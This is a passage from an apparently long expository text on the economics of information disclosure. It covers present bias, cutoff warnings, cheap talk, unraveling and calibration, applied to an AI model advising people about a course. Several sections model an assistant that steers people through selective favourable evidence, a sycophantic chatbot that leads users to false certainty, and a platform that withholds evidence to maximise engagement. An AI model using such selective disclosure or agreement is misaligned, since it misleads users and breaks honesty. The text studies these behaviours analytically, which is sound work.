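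Readers who account for how the facts were selected should do at least as well as those who don't, provided their model of the world is right. On homes simulated from the reader's own model, with three facts shown, accounting for the selection reduced the error from 0.27 to 0.23. On the real homes it raised the error slightly, from 0.25 to 0.26, probably because the reader's model of the housing market was wrong and inferences from what the algorithm left out depend heavily on that model. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for readers who take facts at face value. Such a policy can be much worse than the best one for more careful readers, but if their model is right, they still do at least as well with it as readers who take the facts at face value.

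## Withholding information from a person with present bias

The filters for inattentive readers worked by getting people to try harder than they would have chosen to. Someone who reads everything without effort can still be worse off for knowing more if, by October, they will no longer want to follow the plan they made when they enrolled in September.

Economists usually describe present bias with *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. The person counts a reward that arrives now at its full value, and a reward that arrives t periods from now at βδᵗ of its value. The factor δ is ordinary patience and applies equally to every period of waiting. The factor β, between 0 and 1, is an extra discount on everything later than now, and a lower β means a stronger bias.

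Suppose β = 1/2 and δ = 1, a free evening is worth 1 on the night, and an evening of study is worth 1.5 a month later. In September, the person compares the two for an evening in October. Both payoffs lie in the future, so both are halved, and the person prefers study (0.75) to the free evening (0.5). On the evening itself, the free evening is worth the full 1 and study is still worth only 0.75, so the person takes the evening off, despite having learned nothing new since September.

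Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, showed that a person with present bias may do well to avoid information, even when it is free. The person in their model decides whether to consume a good without knowing how much it will affect their future welfare, though they can learn more about the effect. If they cannot commit their later selves to a choice, they may stop learning while they are still unsure, which Carrillo and Mariotti call *strategic ignorance*. For example, a vague belief that smoking is very dangerous may keep somebody from smoking. From more evidence, they might learn that the danger is low enough that they would choose to smoke tomorrow, but high enough that today they would prefer not to smoke tomorrow.

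### Two problem sheets

*Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a persuasion problem. A designer knows the risk, commits to a disclosure policy, and wants what is best for the person, judged by that person's own view at the first date. The paper's examples are tobacco, alcohol and food, but the model also fits somebody taking the statistics course.

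The person has one problem sheet to do in week 1 and another in week 2. Skipping a sheet gives them an immediate payoff of 1, but with probability θ it reduces their payoff by C in a test two weeks later. The risk θ is the same for both sheets and depends on how much practice this person needs. The assistant knows θ, but the person knows only its distribution. The person understands their present bias and foresees what they will do in week 2, but cannot commit in advance.

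In either week, skipping that week's sheet gains 1 now and loses βδ²θC on average. The person therefore skips if the risk they expect is below

t_a = 1/(βδ²C)

and does the sheet if it is above. In week 1, however, they also care about the sheet in week 2. Compared with doing both sheets, skipping both is worth 1 + βδ − βδ²θC(1 + δ) to them in week 1. This is negative if θ is above

t_h = t_a × (1 + βδ)/(1 + δ),

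which is lower than t_a whenever β is below 1. If they know that their risk is between t_h and t_a, they skip both sheets although in week 1 they would rather do both. Mariotti and colleagues call this harmful consumption.

In the worked example, β = 1/2, δ = 1 and C = 3, so t_a is 2/3 and t_h is 1/2. In week 1, a person who knows their risk is 0.6 values skipping the first sheet at 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and skipping the second at 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. They would like to skip this week and work next week, but next week they will think the same way and skip again. Skipping both sheets is worth −0.3 to them in week 1.

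With these numbers, the person's week-1 payoff is 1.5 − 3θ if the risk they expect is below 2/3, and 0 if it is above. Just below 2/3 the payoff is close to −0.5, and at 2/3 it jumps to 0. Because of the jump, the payoff is not convex in the belief, so spreading beliefs out can now lower the average.

### A warning with a cutoff

Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anything from 0.4 to 1. Under silence, the person expects a risk of 0.7, does both sheets and gets 0. Under full disclosure, everybody with a risk below 2/3 skips both, and the average week-1 payoff is

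(1/0.6) ∫ (1.5 − 3θ) dθ from 0.4 to 2/3 = (0.333 − 0.360)/0.6 = −0.044.

The best policy warns everybody whose risk is above 1/2 and tells the rest that theirs is below it. People who get the warning expect a risk of 0.75, which is enough to make them work. Only those below 1/2 skip, and the average is

(1/0.6) ∫ (1.5 − 3θ) dθ from 0.4 to 1/2 = (0.375 − 0.360)/0.6 = 0.025.

The two policies differ only in how they affect people with risks between 1/2 and 2/3. If these people learn their exact risk, they skip, which lowers the average by 0.069. The warning, which is true of everyone who receives it, also goes to people with much higher risks. Those between 1/2 and 2/3 keep working because they don't learn from it that they are among the safer recipients.

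Whether silence is better than full disclosure depends on the range of risks. This table shows the average week-1 payoffs for different ranges, all with a highest risk of 1.

| Lowest possible risk | Silence | Full disclosure | Warning above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.300 | 0.117 | 0.169 |
| 0.3 | −0.450 | 0.026 | 0.086 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.044 | 0.025 |

If the lowest risk is below 1/3, a person who is told nothing expects a risk below 2/3 and skips both sheets. If it is above 1/3, they keep working without being told anything, and full disclosure does more harm than good.

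Mariotti and colleagues prove that for any distribution of risks, some cutoff is optimal. Of all the rules that lead the same share of people to skip, a cutoff is the one that warns those with the highest risks. The skipping therefore does as little harm as possible, and the warning is as alarming as it can truthfully be. Telling people below the cutoff their exact risk has the same effect as telling them only that it is low.

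Some people who would want a warning cannot be given one that works. Suppose β is 0.4 instead of 0.5, so that t_h rises to 0.583 and t_a to 0.833. A warning to everybody above 0.583 would imply an average risk of 0.792, and everyone who received it would skip anyway. The assistant has to raise the cutoff to 0.667 so that the people it warns have an average risk of 0.833. The 14 people in 100 with risks between 0.583 and 0.667 then skip both sheets, although in week 1 they would rather do both. A separate message for this group would not help, because they would infer from it that their risk is only about 0.625. Mariotti and colleagues suggest that alcohol warnings may target pregnant women for this reason, although many other people would do better to drink less.

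In this example, the assistant can warn everyone who would want a warning as long as β is at least 3/7. Below 3/7, fewer people get a warning as the bias gets stronger. If high risks are more common, the assistant can use a lower cutoff, because a warning with the same cutoff then implies a higher average risk.

### Misjudging the strength of the bias

The right cutoff depends on β, which the assistant has to infer from behaviour. The next table gives average week-1 payoffs for two people, with risks again between 0.4 and 1.

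| Policy | Person with β = 0.5 | Person with β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning above 0.5 | 0.025 | −0.280 |
| Warning above 0.667 | −0.044 | 0.053 |
| Full disclosure | −0.044 | −0.058 |
| Silence | 0 | −0.280 |

Underestimating the bias is the worse mistake. The person with β = 0.4 disregards a warning that starts at 0.5 and skips both sheets whatever their risk. Overestimating it only loses the benefit of the warning, so an assistant that is unsure should warn fewer people. In this example, a warning that starts at 0.667 is at least as good as full disclosure for both people.

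Food labels and cigarette packets have to carry the same message for everyone, so Mariotti and colleagues also study a population with two degrees of self-control. The best policy is often a traffic-light system of labels. Suppose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.4 for some people and 0.8 for others. A green label covers risks below 0.375, yellow covers 0.375 to 0.667, and red covers the rest. The yellow label implies an average risk of 0.52, which is enough to stop people with β = 0.8 from skipping but not people with β = 0.4. The red label stops everyone. Each group behaves as it would with a warning designed for it alone.

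This works if the group with more self-control has a β of at least 0.6. If its β is 0.58, the yellow label is slightly too weak to stop that group from skipping. The designer can strengthen the label by moving its lowest risks to green, but then some people with more self-control will skip. The designer can also add risks from the red label, but then some people with less self-control will skip. The best compromise depends on the sizes of the two groups. If the groups are even more alike, the best yellow label may cover both middling risks and the very highest ones, so the colours lose their ordinary meaning.

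When the present-bias parameter β varies continuously across the population, and its distribution meets some conditions, the best policy gives exact figures for risks below a cutoff and the same red warning for all risks above it. It is harder for a single warning to suit everyone when the population is more varied.

### A health authority and a lobbyist

Mariotti and colleagues compare the policy that is best for the person with the policies that a health authority and a lobbyist would choose. The authority wants as little consumption as possible, and the lobbyist wants as much as possible. Both would also use cutoffs. In the course example, the authority might be a strict college and the lobbyist a streaming service. The table again uses risks between 0.4 and 1 and β = 0.5.

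| Policy | Skip both sheets, in 100 | Average week-1 payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Silence (the authority's choice) | 0 | 0 |
| Warning above 0.5 (best for the person in week 1) | 17 | 0.025 |
| Full disclosure | 44 | −0.044 |
| Warning above 0.933 (the lobbyist's choice) | 89 | −0.444 |

The authority says nothing because people who hear nothing already do all their work. The lobbyist warns the 11 people in 100 with the highest risks, and the other 89, hearing no warning, are just reassured enough to skip the work. The assistant that wants enrolment uses the same method, but it leaves the person no worse off than silence would, because they can ignore its evidence. A person with present bias cannot ignore the lobbyist's evidence, because their week-2 self will act on it, and the lobbyist's policy leaves them worse off by 0.444.

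Mariotti and colleagues point out that a policymaker who overlooks self-control problems could mistake the lobbyist's label for a health measure. The label looks responsible from outside because it warns the people most at risk.

The authority and the person agree if the bias is so strong that some people who want an effective warning cannot get one. Both then prefer the lowest cutoff at which people still heed the warning, which is 0.667 when β = 0.4. The lobbyist says nothing in this case, because people who hear nothing skip both sheets.

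### Temptations that people resist

Knowledge can also hurt people who resist temptation, because resisting is unpleasant. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, study a well-meaning expert who advises such a person. They use a 2001 theory by Gul and Pesendorfer, in which the discomfort of self-control equals how much more tempting the most tempting option is than the one the person chooses. Lipnowski and Mathevet's method suggests that this person "should not know what he is missing".

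The advice to withhold information applies only to some kinds of news. In the 2015 version of *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, a consumer decides whether to invest their money or spend it. The adviser should reveal all news about the return on the investment, because it matters only to the consumer's rational side. News about the weather in Hawaii matters only to their tempted side, but withholding all of it may still not be best.

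Suppose the consumer's rational side values investing at 0.6 and a holiday in Hawaii at 0, whatever the weather. The tempted side loses 1 if the consumer invests when it is sunny there or goes when it rains, and the chance of sun is 60 percent. If the adviser says nothing, the consumer invests. The tempted side expects to lose 0.6 from investing and 0.4 from going, so resisting temptation lowers the consumer's payoff by 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.4. If the adviser always reveals the weather, the consumer invests without temptation when it rains and goes on holiday when it is sunny, for an average payoff of 0.24.

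The best policy recommends a holiday on one third of sunny days and investing on all other days. Because some sunny days are set aside for holidays, a consumer who hears "invest" thinks that sun and rain are equally likely and feels no net temptation. They hear this 80 percent of the time, so their average payoff is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Lipnowski and Mathevet also prove that when a person dislikes information for its own sake but can use it, an adviser only needs to recommend actions.

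For a student working on a problem sheet, tonight's concert listings are like the weather in Hawaii, and the difficulty of next week's test is more like the return on the investment. An assistant could reasonably not mention the concerts but be open about the test.

### When full disclosure stays best

In *Inform and Persuade*, Bißbort, Heyen and Shayegh (2026) find that full disclosure is optimal when a benevolent expert advises someone who either neglects relevant considerations or updates incorrectly, even though partial information can leave this person worse off than none. This seems to contradict the case for cutoff warnings, which also assumes a benevolent expert. Their result assumes a choice between a safe option and a risky one, and biases that are moderate and monotone.

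The January 2026 version of *Inform and persuade* illustrates the problem with a drug treatment that clears malaria parasites from the liver but is dangerous for patients with an inherited enzyme deficiency. A clinician can order a test of intermediate accuracy or a very accurate one. The better test can be safe when the weaker one is not. Suppose 40 percent of patients have the deficiency. The treatment is worth −6 to them and 1 to everyone else, but patients underrate the danger and count the −6 as −2. With no test, they refuse the treatment and get 0. With a test that is right 75 percent of the time, patients whose result shows no deficiency accept the treatment when they should still refuse, and the average payoff falls to −0.15. A perfect test raises it to 0.6, because even patients who underrate the danger refuse a treatment they know will harm them.

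The difference probably depends on whether the bias still distorts choices under full information. A moderate bias misleads people while they are unsure, but once they know the state, they choose as the expert would want, so full disclosure is optimal. In the problem-sheet model, someone who knows that their risk is 0.6 still makes the choice that their week-1 self regrets.

But a risk of 0.6 still leaves open whether this person will lose anything by skipping. Suppose the assistant could tell for certain whether a person needs the practice. Those who need it lose C for each sheet they skip, and the others lose nothing. With an average risk of 0.7, 30 people in 100 would learn that they can skip both sheets, and each of them would gain 1.5. The other 70 would do both sheets, because a certain loss of 3 counts as 1.5 even after the discount. The average gain is 0.45 per person, far above the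 0.025 from the best warning about risk, and no policy can do better. Present bias of this strength is therefore a reason to withhold odds, but not to withhold a definite answer. A person with β below 1/3 would skip even if they were certain of the loss, so full disclosure would not help them either.

### Which self to serve

Warning people for their own good favors the preferences they have when the assistant chooses its policy. It isn't obvious why those should count for more than the preferences the same people have in week 2. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla (2004), in *Time-Inconsistency and Welfare*, raise this objection to cigarette taxes. They argue that the taxes help the smoker now but harm her later selves, who want less restraint, and they look instead for policies that benefit a smoker at every point in life.

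By that standard, the case against full disclosure in the example is stronger than the case for the warning. In week 2, someone who has skipped both sheets values the result at 1 − 3θ, since they have one free evening and two possible losses ahead. Someone with no present bias would value it at 2 − 6θ.

| Whose standard | Silence | Warning above 0.5 | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person in week 1 | 0 | 0.025 | −0.044 |
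| The person in week 2 | 0 | −0.058 | −0.267 |
| Somebody with no present bias | 0 | −0.117 | −0.533 |

Full disclosure does worst by all three standards, but whether the warning is better than silence depends on the standard. Carrillo and Mariotti have a more general result. In their model, every equilibrium with strategic ignorance is strictly better for all of the person's selves than the equilibrium in which the person learns everything.

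This reply is weaker in week 2. The week-2 self dislikes full disclosure mainly because the week-1 self would also have used the information and left the week-2 self with the consequences. Once the first sheet is done, this can no longer happen. A person who received the warning in week 1 would now gain 0.042 on average, by their own week-2 standard, from learning their exact risk, so they have a reason to ask for it.

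If the assistant answers in week 2, people with risks between 1/2 and 2/3 skip the second sheet, and the average week-1 payoff falls to −0.079. This is worse than if the assistant had told them everything in week 1, because they did the first sheet and then lost the benefit of the plan. Withholding therefore works only if the assistant is willing to refuse to answer an adult's direct question about their own prospects.

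An assistant can refuse to provide information, but it cannot control what the person finds elsewhere. *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment* (Kitano and Yanagita, 2026) treats a voter's present self as the sender and their future self as the receiver. The present self wants to judge a candidate on policy alone, but knows that scandals will sway the future self. The voter can mute topics or block sources now, but cannot predict what else a news feed will show them.

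Suppose approving a candidate with good policies is worth 1 and approving one with bad policies is worth −1. The future self adds 2 to this if the candidate's record is clean and subtracts 2 if there is a scandal, and all four combinations are equally likely. A voter who reads about policy and sees nothing else approves exactly the right candidates and averages 0.5, but the worst possible news feed could reduce this to −0.17 by revealing scandals selectively. A voter who reads only about scandals is sure of averaging 0, because nothing they learn later about policy will change their vote. Kitano and Yanagita show that no disclosure rule can guarantee more than full disclosure, which also guarantees 0 here. Hiding a distraction can therefore backfire if the person is likely to come across it anyway.

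The assistant could ask people in advance what they want it to withhold. In the example, a person who understood the options in week 1 would choose the cutoff warning, so the assistant would be carrying out their own plan. But people may also ask not to know something so that they can indulge themselves. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 percent of subjects chose to ignore free information about calories, and at-risk subjects ate significantly more calories as a result. Somebody who asks not to hear how risky it is to skip a problem sheet may be protecting their plan to study or looking for an excuse to drop it, and the assistant could not tell which from the request alone.

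## When the person cannot see or trust the disclosure policy

The persuasive policy for the statistics course relies on people knowing that it shows a favourable account to three in seven of those the course would not suit. They cannot learn this from the account itself. The cutoff warning also depends on the person knowing the rule and the assistant following it.

### What could hold an AI model to a policy

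*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) separates commitment into three parts: the receiver knows how the sender gathered its information, the sender passes on whatever it found, and the sender cannot fake a result. Fixed weights, a published specification, outside tests or the developer's reputation could provide some of this commitment for an AI model.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same until the developer changes them. While the weights are fixed, the same input gives the same probability distribution over outputs. But the input includes instructions from the company that runs the assistant, which users may never see. Adding one line about promoting courses can change the disclosure policy without changing the weights, and an update can replace the policy overnight. Users also can't learn what the policy is just from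 knowing that the weights are fixed.

A published specification describes how the developer wants the model to behave, which may differ from how it does behave. The specification may also be too vague to help anyone interpret a message. For example, a promise of balanced advice does not specify whether one in seven or three in seven unsuited people see a favourable account.

Outside testers can estimate what fraction of people unsuited to the course would still get a favourable account of it. If they submit 200 profiles of such people and count the favourable accounts, their estimate will be within about 7 percentage points of the true figure. A single user can't do this because they see only one account. But the testers need to know whom the course would not suit, and their estimate holds only for the version of the assistant and the instructions they tested.

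Reputation gives the company a reason to keep behaving well after the test. Arieli and Stewart cite models in which, under some conditions, a sender with a reputation to maintain does about as well as one with full commitment. But people who enrol find out whether the advice was good, and people who skip the course usually don't, so reputation is better at discouraging the company from wrongly recommending the course than from wrongly advising against it.

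### Advice that nobody can check

If the person can't check the assistant's claims and nothing commits it to a disclosure policy, an assistant whose goal is enrolment will tell everyone that the course is a good fit. The person learns nothing from this and skips the course.

Some communication is still possible when the conflict of interest is smaller. An assistant that wants the person to study a fixed number of hours beyond what suits them discloses everything when it can commit to a policy. Without commitment, Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model applies. Suppose the number of hours that suits the person is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the assistant wants them to study one hour more than that. If the person believed exact figures, the assistant would overstate each one by an hour, so the person cannot believe them.

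People can believe the assistant when it tells them whether their ideal is above or below 3 hours. Those who hear "below" study 1.5 hours, and those who hear "above" study 6.5. When the ideal is exactly 3, the assistant wants 4 hours, which is halfway between the two. It prefers 1.5 for any lower ideal and 6.5 for any higher one, so it has no reason to lie.

The table shows the most informative advice that the person can believe, with their loss again equal to the squared error in hours.

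| Extra hours the assistant wants | Different messages | Person's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.08 |
| 2.5 or more | 1 (no information) | 8.33 |

If the assistant could commit to a disclosure policy, the person's loss would be 0 in every row. The assistant loses as much as the person does from being unable to commit, because the person's errors add to its own loss.

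Advice can also lose information when the adviser has no bias at all. Huang and Ouyang, in *Soft Information, Hard Decisions*, model an AI that knows the right investment for someone who prefers shares and for someone who prefers bonds, but not which of these the investor is. The investor is still finding out too. The AI recommends an average of the two investments, weighted by its own belief p̂ that the investor prefers shares. An investor whose belief is p has to correct for the difference, at an average cost of

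(p − p̂)² / (p̂² + (1 − p̂)²).

An investor at 0.3 loses 0.08 with an AI at 0.5 but only 0.05 with an AI at 0.1, although both AIs are equally far from the investor's belief. The investor can work back more easily from a recommendation that mostly reflects one investment than from an even blend. Huang and Ouyang conclude that the best AI may be more opinionated than the investor.

### Reading silence as bad news

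The assistant's position changes if it can prove what it says and cannot lie. Suppose the course is equally likely to be a poor, middling or good fit, worth 1, 2 or 3 to the person. The assistant knows the fit and wants the person's estimate of that value to be as high as possible. It can prove the fit or say nothing.

| Fits the assistant is silent about | Person's estimate after silence | Fit it gains by proving |
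|---|---|---|
| Poor, middling and good | 2 | Good |
| Poor and middling | 1.5 | Middling |
| Poor | 1 | None |

If the assistant were always silent, the person would estimate the fit at 2, so the assistant would do better to prove a good fit. Silence would then mean a middling or poor fit, worth 1.5 on average, so the assistant would do better to prove a middling fit too. It ends up silent only about poor fits, and a sceptical person knows this. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

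In the original course example, unraveling produces full disclosure, so 30 people in 100 enrol and all 100 choose correctly. Only 70 choose correctly when the assistant can commit to its persuasive policy. So if the assistant's statements must be true, the person is better off when this assistant cannot commit.

Unraveling is incomplete if the assistant may have no evidence. Suppose it has none half the time. If it stays silent, the person will then expect an average fit of 1.75. An assistant that knows the fit is poor can conceal this by staying silent, because the person can't distinguish it from one that has no evidence.

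Disclosure also depends on the person being sceptical enough about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback, and somebody choosing one evening course gets almost no feedback. If they read silence as 1.5 when it really means 1, the assistant gains by hiding a poor fit.

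### When the committed outcome survives

The unraveling argument assumes that the assistant already has its evidence. Arieli and Stewart let the sender choose what evidence to gather. The sender runs a random number of experiments, which the receiver doesn't see, and discloses whichever results it likes, but it cannot fake them. They prove that the sender can still do as well as with full commitment, on two conditions. It must always be able to run at least one experiment, and the receiver must have a "punishing" response that the sender never prefers to the responses it gets under the committed policy. An assistant that always wants enrolment meets the second condition, because the person can skip the course.

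For example, suppose the assistant can analyse the person's reading history either once or twice, with equal probability, and shows a favourable result if it gets one. Each analysis is always favourable when the course would suit the person. If it were also favourable for three in seven of the people the course would not suit, the possible second attempt would produce too many favourable results for the person to trust them. The assistant therefore uses a stricter analysis, which is wrongly favourable for only 32 percent of those people. If the person assumed there was only one attempt, a favourable result would imply a 0.57 chance that the course suits them. Allowing for a possible second attempt lowers this to 0.5, the same as under the committed policy. The person skips the course if the assistant shows nothing or a different kind of analysis.

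If the assistant sometimes has no evidence, it can still achieve its best outcome only if the committed policy leads to its least preferred action at least as often as evidence is missing, in every state. The course example does not meet this condition, because everyone the course would suit enrols under the committed policy. But the loss can be small. If the assistant has no evidence 10 percent of the time, 27 of the 30 people the course would suit can still get a favourable result, and so can 27 of the others, so enrolment falls from 60 to 54.

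### A policy that holds most of the time

Prompts and updates can make a published policy only partly reliable. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, model partial reliability with a probability ρ that the sender's message comes from its announced policy. Otherwise, the message comes from a private revision that the sender makes after learning the state. The receiver knows ρ but can't tell whether a message came from the policy or the revision. A hidden change to an assistant's instructions could have much the same effect as this revision.

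Suppose first that the person cannot check claims. When the policy fails, the assistant tells everyone that the course is a good fit. The person will accept that recommendation only if it goes to at most three in seven of the people the course would not suit, so the policy must hold at least four times in seven, or 57 percent of the time. Above that level, the assistant makes up for the failures by announcing a stricter policy. If the policy holds 80 percent of the time, for example, the assistant announces that it will recommend the course to two in seven of the people it would not suit, and the failures bring the total to three in seven.

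If claims must be true, the assistant's best commitment is to stay silent about good fits, so that people will enrol when they hear nothing. When the policy fails, the assistant proves good fits and hides bad ones, so silence again suggests a bad fit. The assistant therefore gains from the policy only if it holds at least 70 percent of the time. The table applies these results to 100 people.

| How often the policy holds | Enrol, claims uncheckable | Right choices | Enrol, claims must be true | Right choices |
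|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 65% | 60 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 80% | 60 | 70 | 54 | 76 |
| 100% | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |

Making this assistant's policy more reliable never helps the person, and it hurts them when claims must be true. But for an assistant with a constant bias about study hours, committing to a policy eliminates the person's loss. So whether people should want an assistant to be able to commit depends on its objective.

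Fréchette and colleagues tested the model with 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn containing one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Players kept the same role for 25 rounds but changed partners at random. The analysis uses the last ten rounds. The table gives the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that a perfect reasoner would make from the sender's messages.

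| How often the policy held | Must be true: predicted | Observed | Could be false: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Commitment moved results in the predicted direction, both when messages had to be true and when they could be false. Receivers also understood that commitment mattered, since they paid little attention to the announced policy when it held only 20 percent of the time. Theory predicts that fully committed senders will reveal the same amount whether or not their messages must be true, but they revealed far more when their messages had to be true. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders behaved as if they could not commit at all. These senders revealed too much when messages had to be true and too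 little when messages could be false.

A ban on false statements may therefore protect people better than the theory suggests. But this result may not carry over to companies, because a company that can compare policies across millions of conversations is less likely than a student to overlook the advantages of commitment.

### Taking "good fit" at face value

In these models, anyone interpreting silence or a favourable result allows for the sender's selective disclosure. But receivers trusted senders too much in earlier cheap-talk experiments that Fréchette and colleagues review, including one by Cai and Wang in 2006. If an assistant says "good fit" to everybody, a person who takes it at face value always enrols and makes the right choice 30 times in 100, compared with 70 under silence.

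A ban on false statements does not fully solve this problem. Suppose the assistant supports "good fit" with a genuine account by a former student with similar tastes. Each account is favourable with probability 0.8 if the course would suit the person and 0.2 if it would not. The assistant has several accounts and shows a favourable one if it has one. The face-value reader treats this as a random account, raises their belief to 0.63 and enrols. The careful reader knows how many accounts the assistant had.

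| Accounts to choose from | Face-value readers who enrol, in 100 | Their right choices | Careful readers' right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 54 | 74 | 74 |
| 3 | 64 | 66 | 70 |
| 5 | 77 | 53 | 70 |
| 10 | 92 | 38 | 70 |

When the assistant has three accounts to choose from, a favourable one is worth only 0.47, so careful readers ignore it and skip the course. Readers who take it at face value still enrol, and do worse than if the assistant had shown them nothing. Their choices get worse as the assistant's stock of true accounts grows, and an assistant with access to thousands of reviews can nearly always find a favourable one.

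These readers would be no worse off under the committed policy than if the assistant said nothing. But an assistant that knows they don't allow for selection has no reason to stop at three in seven.

### Predictions within a calibration limit

Requiring predictions to be accurate on average is one way to protect people who take them at face value. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for example, 70 percent of the people it gives a 70 percent chance have the outcome. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study a principal who can choose any predictor whose calibration error stays below a limit. In the simplest version, the error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the true frequency. They describe this as a weak form of commitment, because the principal doesn't have to settle on a particular policy and the person doesn't have to know the prior or use Bayes' rule.

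An assistant can steer people even when its predictions are perfectly calibrated. It can tell 60 people in 100 that the course has a 50 percent chance of suiting them and tell the other 40 that it has no chance. Both predictions are exactly right, but this is the same persuasive policy as before. People who take the predictions at face value do no better than if the assistant had said nothing.

Any permitted error makes people worse off in this example. If the assistant says "50 percent" to 70 out of 100 people, and the course would suit only 30 of those 70, the true frequency is 43 percent. The gap of 7 points affects 70 percent of people, so the average error is 5 points. For every 100 people, each additional point of permitted error leads to two more enrolments and two fewer right choices, until everybody enrols at 20 points.

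Feng and Tang find a more general pattern when the principal's payoff depends only on the prediction. The principal's best predictor overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and is accurate in between, although some of these ranges may be empty. In their example with four actions, some error helps the person. The person's payoff is 0 with perfect calibration, falls to about −0.25 as the permitted error rises to 0.025, and then rises to about 2.2 at 0.05. Beyond that, it falls sharply because the prediction that leads the person to take their riskiest action is no longer reliable.

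Outsiders can test a model's calibration without seeing its instructions. But for the course, they would see outcomes only for people who enrolled. If the assistant wrongly told someone that they had no chance of enjoying statistics, and they didn't enroll, nobody would find out that the prediction was wrong.

### Advice without reasons

When an assistant disagrees with a person and gives no reason, the person has to guess why. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two possible causes. The AI may have noticed something the person missed, such as an abnormality on an X-ray, or the two may have seen the same evidence and interpreted it differently.

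In their main case, a doctor thinks a patient is healthy and the AI recommends the opposite diagnosis. The doctor and the AI both sometimes miss abnormalities but never see ones that aren't there, and both can misjudge which of two features matters. If the AI shows that the doctor missed an abnormality in the feature she considers important, she always changes her mind. If they disagree only about which feature matters, she changes her mind only if her judgment on that question is poor enough.

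An AI that gives only its recommendation can persuade doctors who would have rejected its reasoning. Without seeing the reasoning, a doctor cannot rule out that she missed something, and this may be enough to change her mind. The effect is stronger for less attentive doctors, who are more likely to have missed something.

Being persuasive does not make this AI more useful. If the doctor cares only about accuracy, seeing the AI's evidence can only help her. The evidence can help even when she and the AI agree, because the AI may have detected an abnormality that it gave little weight but that would change her diagnosis. Li and colleagues find exceptions when doctors reject good advice to protect their reputations, or when the lack of an explanation leads them to investigate more.

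The AI in this model gives its honest opinion. An assistant whose goal is enrolment could exploit the same uncertainty by saying "I think you'd enjoy it" without explanation, since the person may assume the assistant noticed something in their reading history.

### An assistant that agrees with the user

An assistant can also mislead people without preferring any particular belief or action. A *sycophantic* chatbot favours responses that support whatever the user has just said. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate conversations between such a chatbot and a user who at first thinks yes and no are equally likely answers to a question.

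In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing each answer with the probability she currently gives it. The bot then privately sees two facts, each of which points to the truth with probability 0.6. With probability π, it gives the response that most strengthens the opinion she stated, and otherwise it reports one of the facts at random. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user ever became at least 99 percent confident in the false answer.

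The first user reasons correctly but assumes that the bot is impartial. If a sycophantic bot can invent facts, the share of conversations that go wrong rises from almost zero at π = 0 to one half at π = 1. A bot limited to true facts does less harm, but the share is still significantly higher at π = 0.1 than at 0. When the user states the false opinion, at least one of the two facts supports it 64 percent of the time, while a randomly chosen fact would support it 40 percent of the time. Like the face-value reader of students' accounts, she treats a selected fact as a random one. This makes her next opinion more likely to be false, and the bot supports that opinion too.

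Chandra and colleagues also gave the user a correct model of the bot, leaving her unsure only about π. This greatly reduced the number of false convictions but did not eliminate them. When the bot could invent facts, the rate of false convictions was significantly higher than with an impartial bot for π between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate fell when π was 0.6 or higher, because the user could tell that the bot was agreeing with everything. When the bot was limited to true facts, the rate kept rising with π. This bot misled informed users more often than the one that invented facts, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

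An informed user's risk is strictly limited, although the paper's title could suggest that careful reasoning offers little protection. When her model of the bot is right, at most 1 in 100 of the beliefs she holds with 99 percent confidence can be false. If she starts from even odds, she can therefore reach such a false belief in at most about 1 percent of conversations, averaged over the values of π she considered possible. This limit does not apply to a user who assumes the bot is impartial. Even a small rate matters when there are many users, and Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people.

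## Disclosure over repeated conversations

An assistant that someone uses every day, or for a whole evening, can choose when to tell them things as well as what to tell them. Timing matters most if the assistant earns more the longer they stay.

### An assistant rewarded for time

In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2026) study a platform that supplies evidence to a user making a decision. The user can stop reading and decide at any moment. Each minute of reading lowers the user's payoff by the same amount, and the user can process information only at a limited rate. The platform chooses its policy to maximize engagement, regardless of what the user decides, and the user knows this policy.

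Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that a course will suit them. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, each hour of reading subtracts 2 from their payoff, and they can process at most 1.44 bits an hour. These numbers come from Hébert and Zhong's example, with the hour as the unit of time. A person who controlled the evidence would read until one answer had a probability of 0.73. A platform that profits from all engagement holds its evidence back until it can send a message that raises this probability to 0.92.

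| | Person's best policy | Platform's best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 7 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Right choices in 100 | 73 | 92 |
| Average payoff from the choice | 0.46 | 0.85 |
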